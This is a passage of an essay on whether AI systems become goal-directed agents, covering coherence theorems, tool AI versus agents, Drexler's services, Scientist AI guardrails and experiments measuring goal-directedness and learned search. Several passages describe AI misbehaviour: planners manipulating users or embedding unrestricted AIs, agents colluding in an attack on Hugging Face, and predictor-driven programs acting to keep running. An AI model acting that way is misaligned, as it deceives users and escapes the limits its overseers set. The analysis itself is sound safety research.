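The theorem is therefore a compact way of describing preferences. It doesn't require an agent to prefer Rome or imply that the agent calculates anything, and it contains nothing about losing money. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, examined the results cited in support of step 1 and found that none of them establishes it. Leonard Savage's theorem resembles von Neumann and Morgenstern's but also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they restrict only an agent's beliefs. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

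So step 1 needs a separate money pump for each axiom, and each one relies on assumptions about how the agent behaves. Gustafsson's book gives arguments for all four axioms, but the philosopher Adam Bales points out that the argument for continuity doesn't involve a sure loss. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to escape a 10% risk of some outcome, and also pay a penny to escape a one-in-a-billion risk. That looks like poor judgement, but the agent lowers its risk each time it pays.

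### A utility function for everything

In 2018 Rohin Shah objected that the conclusion is nearly empty, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. The agent that lost $3 to the money pump could accept or refuse each of three offers, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible histories. It accepted all three, so it maximised the utility function that assigns 1 to that history and 0 to the other seven.

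If chance plays a part, the construction can reward actions instead. At each step, the agent gets one point for doing what its policy prescribes given the events so far. Over 100 steps the policy scores 100, and any policy that departs from it scores less. Shah applied this to a robot that only twitches, which nobody would call goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* accepts his conclusion that coherence doesn't logically require goal-directed behaviour.

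People have preferences about histories, so such preferences are not just a mathematical trick. In an essay by Katja Grace that AI Impacts cross-posted, an airline boasts of having money-pumped a customer, who isn't worried. Someone who flies out and back ends up at home with less money, but they wanted the trip.

#### Simple goals over outcomes

Defenders reply that they never meant utility functions like these. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez calls Shah's argument technically sound but thinks it misses an important connection between consistent preferences and goal-directed behaviour.

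Simplicity may connect consistent choice to maximising. A function that assigns 1 to everything that happened is as long as the record of what happened, and we can't write it down until afterwards. The goal "win at chess" is short, and it helps predict Deep Blue's moves in games it hasn't played yet. If we allow only simple goals about how things turn out, the money pump argument works again. An agent that cares only about what it holds at the end, and prefers more money to less, can't be content to finish with A and $7 when it could have had A and $10.

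But the theorem works equally well whether "outcomes" means final holdings or entire histories, so the restriction needs other support, which defenders usually seek in training. If developers grade an agent by its results, a policy of trading in circles gets a lower score, and ordinary training is very unlikely to give an agent a preference for circular trades. Memory also limits what an agent can want, because a utility function that assigned an unrelated number to every possible history would be far too large for any computer to store.

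These are good reasons to expect trained agents to care about results to some extent. The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept working towards a passing score for days, which fits this expectation. But this evidence is about what training produces, and it doesn't depend on any theorem.

The evidence also doesn't show that training produces agents that care *only* about results, because developers can grade how a system got them. Suppose a trading agent is scored against a second program that seeks only profit. The agent gets 1 point for copying the program's next trade if that trade is legal, and 1 point for doing nothing if it isn't. This utility function is fairly simple, given a way to recognise illegal trades, and the agent fits it perfectly, so its preferences are consistent. It will still pass up any profit that requires breaking the law. Such an agent might be difficult to train,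 especially if illegality is hard to detect.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends a weaker claim against Shah, that coherence pushes systems towards having goals but doesn't guarantee that they end up with them. This could happen in a system that acts partly from habit and partly from a concern for outcomes. The concern for outcomes gives the system a reason to remove habits that waste money, while the habits give it no reason to remove anything, so over time the concern for outcomes comes to control its behaviour.

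This is a better argument than the original because it describes a process that could happen. It assumes a system that already cares about outcomes and can change itself, so it can't explain where that concern came from. Grace's later point that such pressures have only finite strength also applies here.

### An agent that can't decide

Thornley's main objection concerns completeness. An agent can violate this axiom even if it has to choose something, though people often assume otherwise, because it can lack a preference between two things without being indifferent between them. Adding a dollar to one of them reveals the difference. Someone indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever one gets an extra dollar. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album probably still can't choose if the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential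 gap, and no utility function fits the preferences of an agent that has one.

In a money pump against this agent, the agent starts with the egg. The trader offers to swap the album for it. If the agent accepts, the trader offers to give the egg back for the album and $1.

| What the agent does | What it ends up with |
|---|---|
| Keeps the egg | Egg |
| Takes the album and keeps it | Album |
| Takes the album, then pays to get the egg back | Egg, but $1 poorer |

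The agent has no preference between the egg and the album, or between the album and an egg that costs $1, so it might accept both offers. It would then be $1 worse off than if it had kept the egg.

Thornley's answer is that the agent should never choose something it likes less than an option it has already turned down. After turning down the egg, it won't take the egg minus a dollar, so it keeps the album. This doesn't go against its preferences, because it never preferred the egg minus a dollar to the album.

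He also proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows all the offers in advance, and it can predict its own later choices. The rule could force a bad choice only if every remaining option were worse than one the agent had already turned down. An agent that foresaw this wouldn't have turned that option down.

Gustafsson has a stronger money pump, in which the agent's preferences force it to lose at every step. The argument relies on the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still get, so the agent's earlier refusal of the egg can't count against buying it back. But Gustafsson is arguing about what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about machines. Thornley points out that a machine can take its past choices into account and has a good reason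 to do so.

Rules like this can still let an agent miss a free gain. Thornley discusses John Wentworth's alternative, in which an agent trades only for something it strictly prefers. That agent keeps the egg and never loses a dollar. But suppose the second offer is to swap the album for the egg plus $1. The agent refuses the first swap, so it never reaches the second and misses a free dollar. Thornley's rule, read literally, allows the same mistake, because an agent that keeps the egg at the start hasn't previously turned anything down. An agent could avoid the mistake by comparing whole plans in advance and discarding any plan whose result is worse than another's. It still wouldn't have to rank the egg against the album.

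#### Replies to Thornley

Part of the dispute over Thornley's essay is mostly about what the phrase "coherence theorem" means. A commenter called the essay's title plainly wrong, because the theorems exist and do concern consistency. Thornley answered that he was using the phrase as earlier writers had, for a theorem linking the lack of a utility function to dominated strategies.

The same commenter also argued that a powerful AI might violate the axioms only in some tiny case that never comes up, which would make no difference to the danger. The commenter then asked for a realistic example of a very capable and useful system that has incomplete preferences and wouldn't seem foolish.

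Some human organisations have gaps in their preferences. A board that acts only when every member agrees, for example, has a preference only where all the members share it. Some such boards run successful companies. This doesn't show that AI systems will have gaps, but it makes it hard to call gaps a sign of incompetence.

Within one series of offers, an agent following Thornley's rule acts as though it had a preference. Once it has the album, for example, it acts as though it preferred the album to a slightly cheaper egg. One could also object that it has therefore in effect formed that preference. But the next day it might keep the egg, and an extra dollar still wouldn't determine its choice, so its behaviour over many days would differ from that of an agent with complete preferences.

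Preference gaps could be useful for safety. MIRI failed to describe an expected-utility maximiser that would let people switch it off but wouldn't try to make them do so. An agent with a suitable preference gap between an early shutdown and a late one wouldn't accept even a small loss to get one instead of the other. Whether developers could train an agent to have that gap, and keep it, is a separate problem.

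### Whether anything punishes inconsistency

Step 2 assumes that developers, competitors or the AI itself will remove any inconsistency that someone could exploit. Bales agrees that efforts to make AI capable will tend to reduce such inconsistencies, but he doubts that they will remove all of them.

He gives the example of a company whose three directors vote on three plans. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y. Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Each director's ranking is consistent, but the board's preferences are circular. Many companies decide by majority vote and survive in highly competitive markets. Presumably this circularity seldom does them much harm, or voting has advantages that make up for it.

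Exploiting an agent with circular preferences is harder in practice than in theory. The trader has to know the agent's preferences, have the right things to offer and get the agent to accept a whole series of trades. Most real exploitation relies on other methods, as when swindlers lie, investors trade with people who know less than they do, or powerful countries threaten weaker ones. An agent can be deceived by a false invoice, for example, even if its preferences satisfy every axiom.

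Removing inconsistencies also has drawbacks. Even approximating an expected-utility maximiser takes effort and computing power that developers could use to make the agent better at its job. Bales adds a stranger drawback for an AI that designs its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and makes its successor consistent by having it prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to trade C for A, which the original AI will regard as paying for something worse.

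Commercial pressure to remove an agent's inconsistencies might be weak, as some invented figures show. An AI agent does 1,000 jobs a day, each worth $100 if it succeeds, and succeeds at 90% of them. Once a day it also loses $3 by trading in a circle. Removing the circle would save $3 a day, while raising the success rate to 91% would bring in another $1,000, so the developers will work on the success rate. If a rival discovers the circle and takes the agent round it 1,000 times a day, the loss grows to $3,000 and becomes worth fixing. Even then, the cheapest fix is probably a rule against that particular trade, which would leave the agent's other inconsistencies in place.

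Training has a similar limitation, because reward depends only on what happens within an episode. If one episode offers a choice between A and B, another between B and C, and a third between C and A, an agent with circular preferences gets what it prefers every time and never goes round the circle, so training has nothing to correct. In a month-long task that includes all three choices, going in circles would waste time and lower the score. Training on longer tasks should therefore remove more of these inconsistencies, at least where the waste is large enough to affect the score.

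Yudkowsky could answer that an AI far more intelligent than people would find its own inconsistencies and correct them with little effort. It might correct many of them, but it would still have to decide which preferences to give up, and its computing power would still be limited. Bales thinks the argument supports a weaker prediction, that AI systems will come closer to maximising expected utility than they otherwise would, especially in situations they meet often or where someone is likely to exploit them. This seems about right, although it leaves open how close they will come.

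### Consistent agents that stop

Even an agent that fits a utility function perfectly can decide it has done enough. Bostrom's paperclip agent built a better scanner because the scanner raised its expected utility by 0.00009. If the agent also had a slight dislike of building things, worth 0.0001 for each extra machine, building the scanner would lower its expected utility, so it would make its 32 paperclips and stop. This agent satisfies all four axioms, just as Bostrom's did, so the axioms give no reason to expect one rather than the other. A small dislike of building isn't a reliable safeguard, though, because the agent might still take some other action that it doesn't dislike.

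The theorem bears on only one of the four claims that people make by calling a system an optimiser, the claim that it is a maximiser, and supports only part of that claim. It implies that a consistent agent has a single objective at a given moment, but not that the agent will have the same objective next week, although an agent that keeps changing its objective can also lose money by doing so.

The theorem doesn't show whether optimisation produced the system. It also doesn't require the system to search, since a stored table of answers can satisfy the axioms as well as a planner can. Finally, it doesn't determine which outcomes the system prefers.

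If we already have reason to think an AI cares about the wider world, we can use the theorem to work out what a consistent version of that AI would do, as Tarsney does for agents with unknown goals. But that reason has to come from how developers train the AI and what they want it to do.

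## Whether developers will build tools or agents

Developers also decide how much an AI can do on its own. They can build tool AI, which returns answers or plans for people to act on, or agents, which take a series of actions towards a goal without anyone approving each step. If tools could provide everything people want from powerful AI, nobody would need to risk building a system that might resist shutdown or seize resources.

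### The Google Maps proposal

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, complained that the institute, later renamed MIRI, had neglected the choice between building tools and building agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program has no goal of getting the car to a destination, so it has no reason to deceive the driver.

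Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs with two steps. Both first calculate which action would maximise some quantity, given a fixed set of data. A tool then displays that action, its likely results and some alternatives, while an agent carries the action out. He wrote that in nearly all modern software, programmers can separate the two steps and write the second one either way. Watson, for example, could simply have shown its top answers and their scores. He therefore thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default.

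His tool is still an optimiser in two of the four senses. It searches while it runs, and if someone asks it how to end a famine, it has to score outcomes in the wider world. It differs from an agent only in what happens to the result.

Karnofsky had worked out the idea a year earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took AI risk seriously. Their exchange (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) began with a phone call, which Amodei joined, and continued by email. Karnofsky wrote a few lines of code for a "Google Maps AGI" (artificial general intelligence). The program goes through every possible action, predicts the outcome and scores that outcome by what the user asked for. It then reports the action with the best score and ends.

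Tallinn objected that anyone could attach a trivial "master" program that keeps asking the tool for the best action and then performs it. His example repeatedly asks which data packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere. Karnofsky agreed that this extension would probably be easy, but he worried more about a person using the tool to take over the world. He thought even a greedy owner would rather ask for weapon designs than let the AI act on its own. He added that Google Maps doesn't drive your car unless you connect the two, and that doing so is "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". But Waymo, which began as a Google project, now sells rides in driverless cars.

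Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky's 2012 essay that most software acts without first displaying a suggestion. For example, a computer reallocates its memory and a car adjusts its fuel mixture automatically. He also thought that Karnofsky's display step hid a difficult problem. The full reason for one of Deep Blue's chess moves is a tree of an enormous number of positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, people may be unable to check its reasoning. They could tell it to prefer plans they find understandable, but a misleading explanation might also satisfy that preference.

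People don't always need to follow the reasoning, because a laboratory can test the protein on cells before giving it to anyone. Testing helps much less with a plan that can be seriously tried only once, such as one for reorganising a country's defences.

### An oracle without goals

In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky said that a Google Maps AGI would be "already immensely goal-oriented". He expected people to follow its plans without really understanding them. Suppose someone asks it to plan a facility that makes a malaria cure. The plan might include a small, unrestricted AI, labelled as something that makes the cure more efficient, simply because such an AI is an effective way to cure malaria.

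Amodei thought people could catch this by asking to see the planner's predictions, which would differ with and without the small AI. Yudkowsky accepted that this could work, unless somebody had tried to make the planner safer by preventing it from looking more than a year ahead.

Amodei also suggested that a system could run an agent-like search internally while doing little more at the top level than printing an answer. Yudkowsky said that having goals at a low level but not at a high level made no sense to him. An ordinary route planner seems to fit Amodei's description, but it is a weak test of what a powerful system would do because it can't represent the driver's reactions. Amodei identified the dangerous case as an AI whose plans include how people will respond to what it tells them. An AI could have that ability and still not use it, if it scores answers only by their accuracy. Yudkowsky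 expected manipulation to be useful for so many goals that a powerful system would come to use it.

They also discussed an oracle (a system that only answers questions) that has no goals at any level. Yudkowsky thought that people might be able to build one, but that it would take 50 years longer than Friendly AI, his term for an AI with goals that are good for humanity. He expected people and AI systems to build powerful AI together, and he didn't see how a system without goals could help design anything. Steinhardt and Amodei pointed out that compilers and proof assistants already helped programmers.

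Later events mostly support Steinhardt and Amodei on this point. Language models were completing programmers' code years before they could work through a project on their own. The programmer supplied the design goal, and the model predicted useful lines of code. Yudkowsky could still say that the most helpful coding systems are now agents, so a developer who insisted on goal-free assistance would fall behind competitors. But that wouldn't show that goal-free assistance is impossible.

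### Drexler's services

The engineer Eric Drexler developed the most detailed alternative to a general agent while working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He calls it Comprehensive AI Services (Drexler 2019, *Reframing Superintelligence*). A service performs a bounded task with bounded resources and time. His main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to translate texts and wouldn't need preferences about the future of the world.

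Many such services could together do whatever a general agent could do, because some of them could develop new services. Suppose a hospital wants software that reads a new kind of scan. One service could propose designs, another could train the candidate models, and a third could check them for errors. The hospital's staff would then decide whether to use the result. The system as a whole would have general intelligence, but no single part of it would need to pursue the hospital's goals.

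Drexler thinks this is also the more natural way for engineers to work. His argument has roughly four steps:

1. People want AI to perform tasks, and a stable product for one task is easier to test than an agent that keeps changing itself.
2. AI research consists of tasks too, so developers can automate it piece by piece.
3. As they do so, AI technology will improve faster and faster, without any system having to rewrite itself.
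4. Technology that could produce a self-transforming general agent could more easily produce services, so the agent would add risk and little value.

He expects strong optimisation to make services narrower. If developers train a translator for both quality and efficiency, any computation it uses for something other than translating lowers its score. The usual view is the opposite, that more optimisation leads to broader goals. His argument holds only if the score covers the behaviour that matters, and a translator's score covers much more of it than a grade for running a business would.

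Drexler also separates learning from acting. A self-driving car doesn't need to learn by itself on the road. Its manufacturer can collect data from the whole fleet, train a new version and test it before release. He thinks human learning is a misleading model here because a person has to learn, decide and act with the same brain.

#### Advice that isn't designed to persuade

Drexler's answer to the fear that a planning tool will manipulate its users is for developers to score the tool only on how well its plan would work *if the user followed it*. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of success if the user follows it, and the user has a 20% chance without it. If the user accepts the plan half the time, the overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40%. By hiding the plan's drawbacks, the tool could raise acceptance to 90% and the overall chance to 56%, so it would gain from hiding them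 if it were scored on the final outcome. It gains nothing under Drexler's scoring, because the plan's chance of success if followed is still 60%.

This improves on simply telling an AI not to manipulate people. But developers have to find out how well plans work, and clients choose their advisers. Drexler accepts that competition may favour systems whose messages are appealing for bad reasons. An adviser trained on customers' ratings would face much the same pressure as the one scored on final outcomes.

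#### Who connects the services

Drexler expects competition to push people into handing AI tactical decisions, such as how a missile defence reacts in the next second, because a slow reaction can lose the battle. He sees little incentive to hand over strategic decisions, because they matter more, they seldom have to be made in seconds, and people can evaluate an AI's advice before acting.

Many decisions fall between the two. A company with 500 services needs something to choose which one to call next and to deal with failures. Employees can do this, but they slow the work down. An AI that does it takes a series of actions without approval of each step, which makes it an agent. Drexler could reply that coordinating services for one project is also a bounded task. Perhaps it is, but in step 4 of his argument he compares services with an agent that transforms itself without limit, and leaves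 out the more ordinary agent that works on a project for a week.

In his report, he acknowledges that people will want systems that plan and act in the world, and he counts agents among the products that services can supply. In a later passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he says that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

### Gwern's case for agents

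The independent writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents because agents would be worth more to their owners and would become more intelligent.

His economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If you speed up only some steps of a process, the remaining steps limit the total gain. If people account for half the time a trading system takes to make a decision, even an infinitely fast algorithm can at most double the system's speed.

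The same thing happens with a coding task of 40 steps. Suppose the AI takes 30 seconds for each step, and a person takes another 30 seconds to approve it. The table shows what happens if a new model is ten times as fast.

| How people approve the work | Total time with old model | Total time with new model |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 40 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Once at the end, for 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 7 minutes |
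| Never | 20 minutes | 2 minutes |

Replacing step-by-step approval with a single review makes the work 1.6 times as fast with the old model and about three times as fast with the new one. So the better the AI gets, the more its owner gains by letting it act alone. Karnofsky had answered the worry about a race for power by describing a programmer who ignores conventional wisdom out of greed, but the incentive in this table applies to any firm that pays its staff by the hour, even one that is neither power-hungry nor reckless.

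Human checking can also become worthless. Gwern describes chess competitions in which players had computer help. At first they chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. By around 2007, he writes, human mistakes increasingly decided the games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Once people can't improve on an AI's choices, requiring their approval slows the AI down without making it safer.

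*Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar result by considering what a tool would recommend. If someone asks a tool for the best plan within their resources, those resources include the tool itself. A good plan for running a warehouse may therefore begin by letting the tool place the orders, and the tool can recommend this without having any goals of its own.

#### Choosing what to learn from

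Gwern's second argument is that intelligence itself benefits from action, because a system that chooses its own experiments can learn more from the same number of them. Suppose a laboratory can run 100 tests to find the strongest of ten materials. It could test each material ten times. But if it instead tests each one three times, drops the weakest five, and divides the remaining 70 tests among the others, each of those gets 17 tests in total.

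He finds choices like this at every level of machine learning. A network can choose which part of an image to examine closely and how long to compute before answering. A training process can choose which examples to use next, and an AI can help choose the design of the next network. He also gives what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always decline to act, so it can do whatever a tool does and sometimes do better.

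The proof depends on conditions that Gwern partly states. The agent needs enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. Its owner must also be willing to pay for the mistakes it makes while learning, which could be expensive if it practises on a live bank account.

His use of "agent" is also very broad. Concentrating on one part of an image is an action in his sense, but it doesn't give a system goals concerning anything outside the image. A ten-line program could run the adaptive plan for the materials. The argument gives a strong reason to expect systems that search and gather information, and a much weaker one to expect systems with goals beyond their tasks. Drexler's services could use all these methods, as long as developers limited which experiments each service could run.

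### What developers have built

AI companies have chosen to build agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, another online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says this is because building agents makes business sense and users want them. Coding agents read files, edit them, run tests and try again when something fails, often without human approval until the end. Research agents search for sources or run experiments in much the same way.

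Large firms are adopting agents quickly. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, although Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

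The benefits have been harder to find. In the McKinsey survey, the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%. Andrej Karpathy said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025 that agents still lacked too many of the abilities they would need to work like an employee, and he expected the problems to take about a decade to fix. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had first worked on the questions rejected both results.

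The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose work MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Those figures would fit Amdahl's law if coding had taken a little over a third of the time needed for a release. This explanation is a guess, but it fits Gwern's point that the slowest steps come to dominate the total time. It also suggests that people still do something valuable in those steps, such as deciding what to build, so removing people from them may not be worthwhile yet.

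Gwern was right about demand, but the evidence on learning is more mixed. Reasoning models vary how long they work on a question, and agents look up information and run code when they need it. Developers also train these models on the results of the models' own attempts. But most of what the models know still comes from pretraining, the passive kind of learning that Gwern expected agents to beat. Developers built agents on top of pretraining, and nobody has shown that agents could replace it.

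#### Services or agents?

A coding agent from 2026 resembles one of Drexler's services in some ways. Somebody gives it a task, it works for minutes or hours, and the session ends. Its weights don't normally change while it works, because the developer trains new versions centrally. Anthropic's index also fits Drexler's prediction that developers would automate AI research task by task. In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI (September 2026) says its "automated research intern" handles well-defined tasks of a few days while people set the research priorities. This is close to Drexler's division between tactics and strategy.

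An AI agent looks less like a service in the way it works. Drexler expected broad abilities to come from combining many narrower systems, but a single general model now translates, writes code and plans experiments. A developer can narrow the agent's task with instructions and permissions, yet most of the model's other abilities remain available for it to use. The agent also chooses its own steps within the task, which may include searching the web or starting other agents.

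Bounded tasks have also been a weaker barrier than Drexler hoped. He argued that developers could readily prevent collusion among superintelligent oracles. The agents that attacked Hugging Face each had a limited task, but hundreds of them worked together anyway. The attack doesn't refute Drexler, because better isolation might have stopped the agents from working together, but it does show that someone has to enforce a task's limits as well as set them.

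### Scientist AI

Some researchers still want to build powerful AI without agency. The best-known proposal is Scientist AI, which Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues describe in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). One part of the system would generate theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions. The system would aim to understand the world, without trying to please people or bring about particular outcomes.

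Scientist AI is also meant to keep track of its own uncertainty. For example, it might assign a 90% probability to a theory that implies a new drug has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and a 10% probability to a theory that implies a 60% chance. A system that used only the more likely theory would report a 1% risk. Scientist AI would weight both theories by their probabilities and report 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 6.9%.

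Bengio and his colleagues also propose using Scientist AI as a guardrail for other people's agents. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if the estimate was too high. Choosing the limit would be difficult. If the guardrail allowed a 0.1% risk for each action, and an agent took 1,000 independent actions at that limit, the chance of at least one harmful result would be about 63%. The guardrail would have to assess whole sequences of actions, including those in which every step looked harmless.

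In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit, to develop the idea. It started with about $30 million from donors including Tallinn. Bengio told the Guardian that he wanted first to demonstrate the method, and then to persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models. He also said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with companies that have far more money, unless those companies adopt the method themselves.

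#### A short program around a predictor

Tallinn's objection from 2011 applies to Scientist AI as well. Someone who has a good predictor and a list of available commands could write a program that does the following:

1. For each command, ask the predictor how likely the goal is if the program runs that command.
2. Run the command with the highest probability.
3. Add the result to the data, and start again.

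The predictor is unchanged and still has no goal of its own, but the combined system searches among actions, scores their outcomes in the world, and tries another when one fails. If achieving the goal requires the program to keep running, and the predictor's predictions reflect this, the program will choose commands that keep it running.

Supporters of Scientist AI can partly answer this by pointing out that a person has chosen and written down the combined system's goal, so nobody has to guess what goal training produced. The predictor can also forecast a command's likely side effects, and a careful owner could block commands with bad ones. The remaining danger comes mainly from careless or malicious owners, which is what Karnofsky told Tallinn he feared most. Making a predictor safe against them would require control over who can use it and which programs can call it.

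The history of language models partly supports the objection, since they began as predictors of text and people soon put them inside programs that ran commands. But early agents, such as AutoGPT in 2023, often got stuck repeating the same steps. They became much more useful after developers trained models by reinforcement learning on long tasks. A short program may therefore be enough to turn a predictor into an agent, though perhaps not a very capable one. LawZero can choose not to train its own predictor this way, but it couldn't stop somebody else from doing so with a copy.

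## What tests show about goals in current systems

Training on long tasks has made AI agents more capable, but an agent can complete a long task through habit, search or both. Calling a system an optimiser can mean any of four things: that an optimisation process produced it, that it searches, that it scores outcomes beyond its task, or that it maximises something. The first is true of every language model, but experiments are needed to find out whether the other three are true of a given model.

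Few tests of goals in AI systems were available in 2023. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, called the evidence that AI systems would seek power against human wishes "concerning but inconclusive". She found many cases of systems exploiting badly specified objectives, but no public example of such power-seeking. One researcher she interviewed suspected that systems then weren't goal-directed enough to show it.

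### A score for goal-directed behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's view that we may credit a system with a goal when doing so helps us predict what it does. They turn this idea into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Their running example is a mouse in the middle of a small grid. Cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which side before it moves.

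The calculation has four steps:

1. Choose a utility function that the mouse might be pursuing, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Describe how a more or less reliable pursuer of that utility would behave. It takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the action's expected utility and a higher β means that it picks the better action more often.
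3. Find the β that best predicts what the mouse really does.
4. Work out how much better these predictions are than the assumption that the mouse moves at random.

For a single choice among n actions, this gives

MEG = the highest value, over all β, of the average of [log π(a) − log(1/n)]

where a is the action the mouse takes and π(a) is the probability that the model in step 2 gave to it.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is log 2, or about 0.69, because the model then gives that move a probability of 2/(2 + 0.5) = 0.8. The average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess would score log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19.

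| Chance of moving towards the cheese | Best β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 95% | 1.47 | 0.49 |
| 100% | Infinite | 0.69 |
| 0% | Minus infinity | 0.69 |

The mouse in the last row always runs away from the cheese. It also gets the top score, because the position of the cheese predicts its behaviour perfectly.

With natural logarithms, 0.69 is about one bit, which is the most that one choice between left and right can reveal. Ten such choices could reveal ten bits. So MEG measures how much evidence of a goal the behaviour provides, not how hungry the mouse is. MacDermott and colleagues also tested MEG on agents crossing a grid of 40 squares beside a cliff. When they enlarged the area that counted as the goal, perfect agents scored lower, because more ways of moving would have reached the goal by accident.

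MEG partly answers Shah's objection that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Researchers can require the utility function to depend only on effects, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and not on the mouse's movements. Without this restriction, any policy with no randomness could get the maximum score. For the same reason, it would be pointless to measure a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes.

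The MEG score still depends on which effects researchers think to measure, and in which situations. In its training mazes, the network that headed for green squares would have looked perfectly directed towards the exit. The method also requires running other policies in the same environment, and the calculation may be impractical for anything much larger than a grid. A stored table of moves can score as well as a planner, so no MEG score shows that a system searches.

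In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They give the example of a mouse that might want a particular piece of cheese or any piece, and might want it now or be content to have it tomorrow. They then add a second mouse, which has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell if it moves away from the cheese. This calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

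They are right that no score reveals a system's one true goal, but experiments can answer some of their questions. Researchers can swap the cheese for another piece, or move it to a new grid, and see whether the mouse still goes after it. Moving the coin in CoinRun answered a similar question. For safety, it is often enough to know whether a system will keep pursuing a particular result after a particular change, even if philosophers never agree on what it wants.

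### Search that nobody programmed

To find out whether a network searches, researchers have to examine its internal activity. They often use a probe, a small separate model trained to extract one piece of information, such as the next move, from that activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. So researchers also alter the activity to see whether the network's behaviour changes.

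In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a program that follows AlphaZero's design. They ran it without its usual search program, so it had to pick its move in a single pass. In positions where the network found one clearly best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Altering the network's activity on the squares of those future moves disrupted its choice of current move unusually strongly.

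So the network looked ahead, although nobody had programmed it to. Looking ahead doesn't by itself amount to search, which involves comparing alternatives, because a strong player who recognises a familiar combination can also see the next few moves without doing that.

Clearer evidence of search came from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) examined a network that had learned the game from reward alone, without being given a planning algorithm. The network can repeat its internal computation several times before each move. Using probes, the researchers could read the routes it was going to push the boxes along. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets as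 the computation repeated. When the researchers changed a route inside the network, its behaviour changed to match.

Taufeeque and colleagues analysed a Sokoban network in more detail in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025). They found that the strength of the activity along competing routes helped determine which route the network kept. A process that extends several options and discards the weaker ones is close to what Hubinger and colleagues meant by an optimiser. This supports their prediction that training can build a search procedure, at least in a network that can compute repeatedly and on a puzzle where a careless move can prevent a solution.

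*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a smaller example in a language model. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented possible last words, including "rabbit" and "habit". It then wrote a line that led up to "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the line ended in "habit" instead, and when they inserted "green", the model wrote a line leading towards that word. Although the model was trained to predict one word at a time, it had chosen a last word in advance, but its plan covered only that one line.

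Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for plans inside gpt-oss-20b, a small open OpenAI model, as it moved through text-based mazes. Probes of the model's internal activations recovered a rough map that usually placed the model and its goal within two squares of their true positions. Of the moves that were wrong in the real maze, 58% were correct on the rough map. Those moves look more like mistakes about the maze than failures to pursue the goal, a distinction that a test of behaviour alone couldn't have made.

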